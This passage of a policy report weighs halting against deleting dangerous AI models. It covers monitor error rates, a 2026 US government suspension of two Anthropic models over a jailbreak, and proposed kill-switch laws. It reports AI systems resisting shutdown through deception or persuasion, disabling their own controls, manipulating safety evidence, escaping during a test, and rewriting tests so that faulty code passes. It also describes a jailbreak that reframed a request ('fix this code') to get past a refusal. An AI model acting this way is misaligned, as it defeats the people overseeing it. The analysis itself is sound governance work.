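In the starting case with files worth $500 million, the first formula favours destruction, because $500 million is less than $1 billion. But waiting is better still as long as *w* is below 0.45%. If the one-percentage-point gap in residual risk built up evenly over ten years of storage, a one-month review would carry a risk of about 0.008%. Real reviews rarely settle a question completely, so the benefit would be smaller, but the risk is so far below the limit that waiting could still be better.

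The economist Michael Hanemann identified two limits to the argument. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. Some information about an AI system does arrive this way, such as another company's report of an intrusion, but investigators can learn much of the rest only by testing the weights. The need for testing strengthens the case for keeping the weights, but testing also means running the model. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) shows that the option value cannot exceed the value of the information. A developer that would delete the model whatever the review found therefore gains nothing by waiting. He adds that some of his conclusions change when there are intermediate choices, as there are here, since a developer can delete most checkpoints and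 seal one copy.

The comparison with land is flawed because a wilderness does no harm while people decide what to do with it, whereas a stored system that escapes may cause a loss as irreversible as deletion. The argument for waiting works only if the system stays halted until they decide.

### When a halt may not hold

Poor security is the simplest reason for a halt to fail. Version 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had a rule for this case. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company could provide immediately, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If these could not adequately reduce the risk, it would delete the weights. If the problem was how people might use the model, the last step was to replace it with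 a weaker one, and Anthropic could later restore the original. The company reserved deletion for cases where it could not store the weights securely, as the formula recommends, and expected to need it rarely. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July no longer contains the deletion rule.

Meeting a security standard does not make *s* negligible. The 2025 standard covered most thieves but excluded government programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that models at that level would not greatly increase the harm such attackers could do. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a system that can build its own successors, because a foreign government would have an obvious use for such a system.

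Gruetzemacher warns that a contained adversarial system may also resist eradication through deception or persuasion. It can do this only while somebody is running a copy, not while its weights are merely stored on a disk. Related models are a less obvious problem. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A company could then restart a halted model on the advice of a closely related model.

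A system might resist destruction more than a pause, though the evidence is slight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a toy model of a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In some conditions, the robot's best policy is to enable only the pause button. The robot's goal is to preserve people's power to act, so the result may not apply to a hostile system, which might disable both. Still, it is a reason to halt a system before trying to delete it if the system can affect its own controls.

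Finally, the people in charge may want the system back. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under the current version, if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but a halt that rests on this commitment could lapse before investigators have finished.

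The leading country may not stay ahead for long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier development stopped. Governments that see the system as a military asset could add to the pressure.

Deletion would slow a restart, but a company eager to restart a halted model would probably be just as eager to rebuild a deleted one, so the pressure raises both *r_d* and *r_h*. Giving outsiders control of the decryption key addresses that pressure more directly and preserves the files.

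### If the stake is extinction

Putting a dollar value on *L* may seem absurd if the possible loss is human extinction. Any ordinary *D* is negligible by comparison, so even the smallest gap in residual risk would appear to justify deletion. Gruetzemacher reasons similarly about containment, accepting catastrophic damage from the shutdown of power and production if that prevents an existential outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes only that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, which is a much weaker claim than saying that anyone should delete a particular model.

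Taken literally, the extinction argument would require deleting almost every advanced model, since each has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Few people accept that conclusion, and even MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using existing models.

The argument also assumes that *D* stays the same as *L* grows, which may be false. The deleted files may contain knowledge that would make the next system safer. Let *q* be the amount by which losing that knowledge raises the chance that the next system causes the same loss, and let *D*₀ be the files' ordinary commercial and scientific value. Then *D* = *D*₀ + *qL*. Putting this into the first formula and dividing by *L* gives

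*p*(*r_h* − *r_d*) > *q* + *D*₀/*L*

As *L* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving a comparison of two probabilities. In the starting case the left side is 0.001, so deletion makes extinction more likely if the lost knowledge raises the risk from the next system by more than 0.1 percentage points. This holds however much weight anyone gives to extinction.

Gan's model suggests that this amount of knowledge might be small. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger from every later AI model. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed and 8% under a policy that puts safety research first. A 1.3% increase in the total hazard would raise 8% to 8.1%. At the scenario's rates, a laboratory could offset that increase by devoting all its computing power to safety research for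 a few days. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

By the same calculation, the reply is weaker if a few more days of research could replace the lost knowledge, because the developer could do that research before building its next system. The loss would then be a short delay, and *D* would no longer grow with *L*. The reply works if the knowledge, such as how training made the model deceptive, can come only from this model. It also works if competition would stop the developer from taking those extra days, which is easy to believe.

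People who favour destruction can answer that researchers would have to run the dangerous system to learn from it. Gan uses the term "state hazard" for the danger that accumulates with every month a model operates, and a test counts as operation. The intrusion at Hugging Face began during such a test, and the agents took more than 17,000 autonomous actions before the company contained them, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

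The danger of research raises *r_h* in the formula. If studying the model increases the residual risk after a halt from 2% to 5%, the gap becomes four percentage points. The knowledge then has to reduce the risk from the next system by more than 0.4 points to justify keeping the model. Researchers could instead leave the weights sealed until they have safer ways to examine them, which would keep *r_h* low. But if the next dangerous system is only months away, the knowledge might arrive too late to help. The disagreement therefore depends on how safely people can study the model and how soon they need the results, and there is little evidence on either.

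### False alarms and missed alarms

The value of *p* depends on how common real emergencies are and how good the monitor is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one run in 1,000 is dangerous and that a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 900 dangerous runs and 9,990 harmless ones, so an alarm has only about an 8% chance of being right. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the run, the chance rises to 89%, so a short wait for that check can be very valuable. But checks are often not independent, and two monitors that read the same falsified log will both be wrong.

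The monitor also misses 100 dangerous runs in that million, and no rule for responding to alarms will help with those. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at a leading laboratory showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models can do. A more sensitive monitor would catch more dangerous runs but also raise more false alarms. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that triggering a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards could cause disruption and economic harm.

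Developers can handle this trade-off by making the monitor sensitive and the first response mild. Throttling a harmless system for an hour causes little disruption, but deleting it by mistake is permanent.

### Evidence for each step

The formula can also give the lowest *p* that justifies a step. A halt that costs *C* is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C*/((1 − *r_h*)*L*). Destruction is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *D*/((*r_h* − *r_d*)*L*). Suppose *C* and *D* are both $1 billion in the starting case. An alarm with about a 0.1% chance of being right would then justify a halt, but destruction would need a chance above 10%, because the halt has already removed most of the danger.

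A reasonable set of standards would follow the ladder of responses.

| Step | Evidence that should be enough | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | One credible alert, even if nobody can explain it yet | Whoever wants to restore full access |
| Suspension | An alert that staff cannot quickly show to be false | Whoever wants to resume the task |
| Halt | A confirmed serious breach, or independent signs that one may be under way | Whoever wants to restart the system |
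| Destruction | Confirmed danger, storage that nobody can make safe enough, and good reason to think deletion will reach the remaining copies | Whoever wants to delete the files |

Destruction, the last step, requires a different burden of proof from reversible measures, which it makes sense to take under uncertainty. Under its 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a dangerous level of capability, it would treat the model as having reached that level and strengthen its safeguards. Such a rule applies more often as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Extra safeguards are an acceptable response to that uncertainty, but extending the rule to destruction would mean deleting models because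 their evaluators were unsure about them.

Existing scales of severity can help with the lower steps. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, level 1 means that warning signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several products or uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. A developer that waited for level 4 before halting a system would probably be too late. But even level 5 would not by itself justify deletion after a successful halt, because the scale measures how a system behaves and not whether anyone can store it safely.

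*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades incidents by persistence as well as severity. Persistence is the more useful of the two for deciding whether to delete a system. If a system keeps coming back after responders have halted it, they have direct evidence that *r_h* is high, though they still need to know whether the new copies came from the stored files or from somewhere else.

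Developers could settle these standards before an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that they announce which tests they will run, which results will trigger a stronger response and which security measures will follow. Setting the rules in advance would make it harder for a company to change the threshold once it has a valuable model to protect. Software could trigger a halt automatically, since people can undo a halt, but deletion should be left to people who have also checked the storage.

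The evidence may be unreliable if AI systems helped to collect it. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" that account for possible manipulation by AI. A dangerous system could make itself look safe, or make a harmless competitor look dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology lists the deletion of successor models among the behaviours it finds in the evidence on current systems. A developer should therefore confirm the danger before deleting anything, using records that neither the suspected system nor the systems investigating it could have changed.

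## What a forced shutdown costs

Only one government order is known to have taken leading commercial AI models offline, and it provides the best evidence on the consequences of a forced shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access returned about 18 days later.

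The government feared that people would use the two models for cyberattacks. Nobody claimed that either model had escaped Anthropic's control, and the company kept the weights and training code. Two services stopped while Anthropic's other models kept running, so this was a suspension on the ladder of responses and caused smaller losses than a full halt would have.

### From launch to restoration

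Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend against cyberattacks. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the hours that followed, partly from unnamed sources on both sides.

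| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
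| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns to general use |

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence "until further notice", threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

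Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

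Using a model over the internet is also probably not an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Fable users receive answers to their questions while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

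The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil the model from Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, which people can laboriously reverse-engineer into something like its source code. The rules don't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the possibility of distillation may not make access to Fable an export either.

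Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot access. Even if he is right, a company facing criminal penalties and with only hours to comply would be unwise to leave its models on.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

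Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether the Bureau had done the evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

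Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's later account adds that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including its weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

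Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down. The closest thing to an outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

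Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, though she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company is not paying her. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her description is hard to reconcile with Sacks' claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". They may partly be describing the same thing in different terms, because a script that proves a repair works can also show how to attack a system without that repair.

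### The terms on which access returned

Mythos came back first, for organisations on a government-approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements. Four days later he dropped the licence requirement.

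By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases. Fable passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

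Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model worldwide, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

### Users, defenders, allies and rivals

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old, so that figure probably describes how many people could use it, not how many depended on it. Most of them could switch to another Anthropic model within minutes. They lost the difference in quality between Fable and its substitute for 18 days, and neither side has estimated what that difference was worth.

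Some businesses may have lost more. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. But Legion made the claim while seeking a court order, and it could hardly have built much on Fable in the three days the model was publicly available.

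The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer networks. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counts nearly 150 security leaders among the signatories. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes the letter's complaint that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". The signatures show how widely the profession shared this view, but not how much damage the order did.

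Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the company's Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found them. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. With so many known flaws still unpatched, losing a tool that finds more for 18 days may have delayed few patches. The loss would be greater for teams that also used the models to write patches.

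The critics made two claims that are in tension, that other models had similar abilities and that the order had deprived defenders of the best tools. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little, and if Mythos was far better, the government had more reason to worry about who could use it. Both claims can be partly true. The trick in the Amazon report may have exposed nothing new, while Mythos as a whole was better than anything else at finding flaws, as Anthropic maintains.

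One cost continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic concedes that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a rate. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, because it would have to block requests that defenders make every day.

Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The administration had already tried to protect the United States from the same risk. A week before it ordered Anthropic to cut off allied countries, it issued a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American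 forces depend.

It is unclear whether this loss of trust changed what anyone bought. Politicians in Canada and Europe had been trying to reduce dependence on American technology well before June, and Retailleau was running for office. Evidence of a lasting effect would be cancelled contracts or public money moving to other suppliers, rather than the complaints made in June.

There is also little evidence that rivals benefited. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says Chinese competitors gained ground but gives no figures. Krikorian notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models around the same time, but they must have started work on them long before the order. OpenAI, an obvious candidate to benefit, was restricted too. When it began releasing its next model on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order also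 left Anthropic free to continue its research, except for work by foreign staff who needed the two models.

Nobody has shown publicly that the suspension prevented an attack, either. It may still have been useful, since a prevented attack leaves little evidence, but the order's benefits are even less well documented than its costs.

### The dispute over precedent

Most critics of the order did not object to the government having such a power. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts, and Amodei had called for one two days before the letter arrived. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal authority at least plausible. He wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the lawyers who later went through its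 text were generally more doubtful. Rozenshtein also called the letter "standardless", because it gave no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to offer, and he wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would create a dedicated power.

Krikorian called the shutdown reckless. He objected that the government published no threshold the model had crossed, no technical finding and no process for contesting the decision. His company had early access to Anthropic's models, so he is not a neutral observer, but this objection doesn't depend on whether the models were safe. A government with good evidence could have published at least an outline of it within days.

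In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues for acting the same day. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, she argues, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. She finds the government's case persuasive on that reading. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

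This defence is strong for a suspension, which is easy to reverse, but it depends on someone judging afterwards whether the suspension was justified. In June nobody independent did so. The company and the department negotiated in private, and the restrictions ended with a set of promises and no public finding on whether the original alarm had been right. An emergency power could let officials act within hours and still require them to give written reasons and face an independent review soon afterwards.

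According to Hoefer, such a review would have to choose between two standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or they could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's tests on eight other models are a nearly complete answer to the jailbreak report under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every advanced model.

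The government might also use such a power to punish a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record behind those actions as "slim". Sacks denied that the June order was connected to them, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. When the government gives no reasons for a shutdown, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to a real emergency or punishing the company.

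A developer might also keep a system running when it should be shut down, since a company that has just launched its most valuable product is badly placed to judge whether to withdraw it. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi mostly sides with Anthropic but warns against assuming that the company will be right next time.

### Whether such orders discourage disclosure

If reporting a weakness can get a model withdrawn, developers and their partners have a reason to report less. The June order is an imperfect test of this, because the trigger was a finding by another company's researchers, not a disclosure by Anthropic. But Anthropic had been unusually open about the dangers of its models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the order on Amodei's "fear mongering", and a competitor who agreed might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about such dangers.

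Most of the evidence that the order made developers disclose less is prediction. Security experts told Axios that developers, fearing punishment, might remove abilities useful to defenders, but that would change the product more than what developers disclose. Krikorian claims that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order was in force. If true, this is a direct example of reduced disclosure, but by the government.

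There is better evidence that companies began telling the government more. Anthropic agreed to share new models, safeguards and jailbreaks with officials, and OpenAI showed the government its next model's capabilities before launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary review process for new models. The threat of another order may therefore increase disclosure to officials. But Anthropic had already been working with the government for almost two years, so not all of this disclosure resulted from the order.

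Two of the companies with most to fear from another order kept publishing damaging information. Anthropic published an account of the jailbreak and its own tests, and opened a programme through which outside researchers can report new jailbreaks. OpenAI later published its record of the Hugging Face intrusion and its August warning about Astra. In both of the main incidents, though, part of the story was already public, so the companies had less to gain from silence.

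A finding that nobody outside the company knows about would be a harder test, and the public would see no sign of it if the company buried it. The lesson a developer takes from June also depends on whose account it believes. Sacks says Anthropic lost its models because it refused to fix a problem, which would give developers a reason to cooperate early. According to Anthropic, a competitor's report of a minor flaw was enough to get a product shut down within a day, which would be a reason to let as few people as possible look for flaws.

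### If the order had required destruction

Destroying the weights would have ended both Fable and Mythos, because they share a model. Customers would have had to wait for Anthropic to train a replacement or move permanently to a competitor. Also destroying the training code would have lengthened the wait. A rival a few months behind would have had time to catch up, whereas the 18-day shutdown made little difference to anyone's competitive position.

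The dispute about the jailbreak would also have been much harder to resolve. Anthropic and CAISI could test Fable's safeguards because Fable still existed. If it had been destroyed, Anthropic could still have shown that other models produced the same exploit, but nobody could have checked what else the jailbreak made Fable do. The new classifier would have had no model to protect, and the government could not have started by letting only trusted organisations use Fable again. If Legion had won its lawsuit, the court could have cancelled the order, but it could not have restored the model.

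Losing the model permanently would have made less difference to some of the other harms. Users would have faced the same disruption on the first night. Much of the damage to allies' trust came from the speed of the decision and the lack of explanation, and restoring access did not undo that damage. But permanent loss would probably have discouraged disclosure far more, since a developer has much more reason to hide a flaw if it risks losing its most valuable model forever than if it risks losing a few weeks of sales.

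Despite these losses, destroying the model would have done very little to reduce the danger described in the Amazon report. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have got the same exploit from any of eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese company that the Commerce Department could not order to delete anything.

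## Who may order a shutdown

A developer can stop its own model at any time, but no American official has a power designed for ordering a shutdown. When the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026, it had to use export controls. Legislators in Washington and advisers to California's governor have proposed more direct powers, and the European Union already has such a power. These measures would let officials halt a model or take it off the market. None expressly provides for destroying a model, and the main American bill would require the developer to keep the weights.

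### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

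The bill covers only large commercial operators. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, such as through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. If training costs fell threefold each year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would fall below the first threshold in a little over two years. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could lower this threshold.

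The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It does not define "shut down" and never mentions training. This is a serious omission for a self-improving system, because a developer might stop serving customers while the system kept training its successor.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred.

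| Covered incident | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

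The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill's definition is much broader than the one in Somani and colleagues' RAND report, which requires human oversight to fail, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the bill, a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes might qualify, since nobody intended that goal. The requirement that an order be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident keeps this from being absurd. For the coding agent, a proportionate order might only restrict what it can edit.

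The trigger is also too narrow. The Secretary can act only after a listed incident has happened, so strong evidence that a system is about to escape would not be enough on its own.

An order would take effect before anyone outside the government had reviewed it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, though the bill does not mention this. The bill also does not give the order an end date or state when the Secretary must lift it.

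After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review. This is stricter than relying on sworn statements, which the Federal Trade Commission accepted in its disgorgement cases.

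The bill therefore authorises a halt but forbids much of what destroying the system would involve. The U.S. House text does not mention training code, however, so a company could delete that without breaching the preservation duty. The duty also begins only with an order, so a developer that erased a model an hour earlier would not violate it, although the erasure might have destroyed evidence.

The text makes no exception for a developer that cannot store the weights safely, although this is where the case for deleting them instead of only halting the system is strongest. It could easily require the company to encrypt and isolate the preserved weights, and allow a court to lift the duty to preserve them if storage failed.

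Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue test of $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from a model takes in $100 million a day and could treat the fine as a business expense. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which might be a stronger deterrent because executives who ignore an injunction risk being held in contempt.

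### Whether the bill would have covered the 2026 incidents

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill as introduced probably would not have applied to either.

A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the evaluation no longer qualified as a test once the agents broke into another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's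 lawyers would rely on that phrase. They could add that the bill concerns systems offered to outsiders.

That second argument would matter even more for a self-improving system. A laboratory might keep the model that does its research for internal use and never sell it. The Secretary could then have no power to stop the laboratory's most capable system.

Researchers at Amazon found the Fable jailbreak by testing, and nobody reported that the model had caused deaths or damage. An order against Fable would have needed a very broad reading of "loss of control". Some people will consider that a strength of the bill, since the evidence against Fable was so weak. But it means the Commerce Department would still have a reason to use export law in the next such case.

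### Its prospects and its rival

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He has some Republican support beyond Moran. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, endorsed a mandatory kill switch in October but opposed a moratorium on development.

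The new Congress should be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. House Democrats have elected Lieu as chair of their caucus. These counts fall short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

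A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it covers development and lets officials act before an incident, but it sets a much higher threshold of danger. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

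### California's path

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative the developer controlled. That definition was clearer than the federal bill is now. It also did not require companies that release open weights to shut down copies outside their control, which would have been impossible.

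Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but in 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not give the state power to stop a dangerous model.

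The escapes of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a kill switch and expand incident reporting to cover loss of control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies worked with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and law at Johns Hopkins University. Newsom released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

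UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every use of the power.

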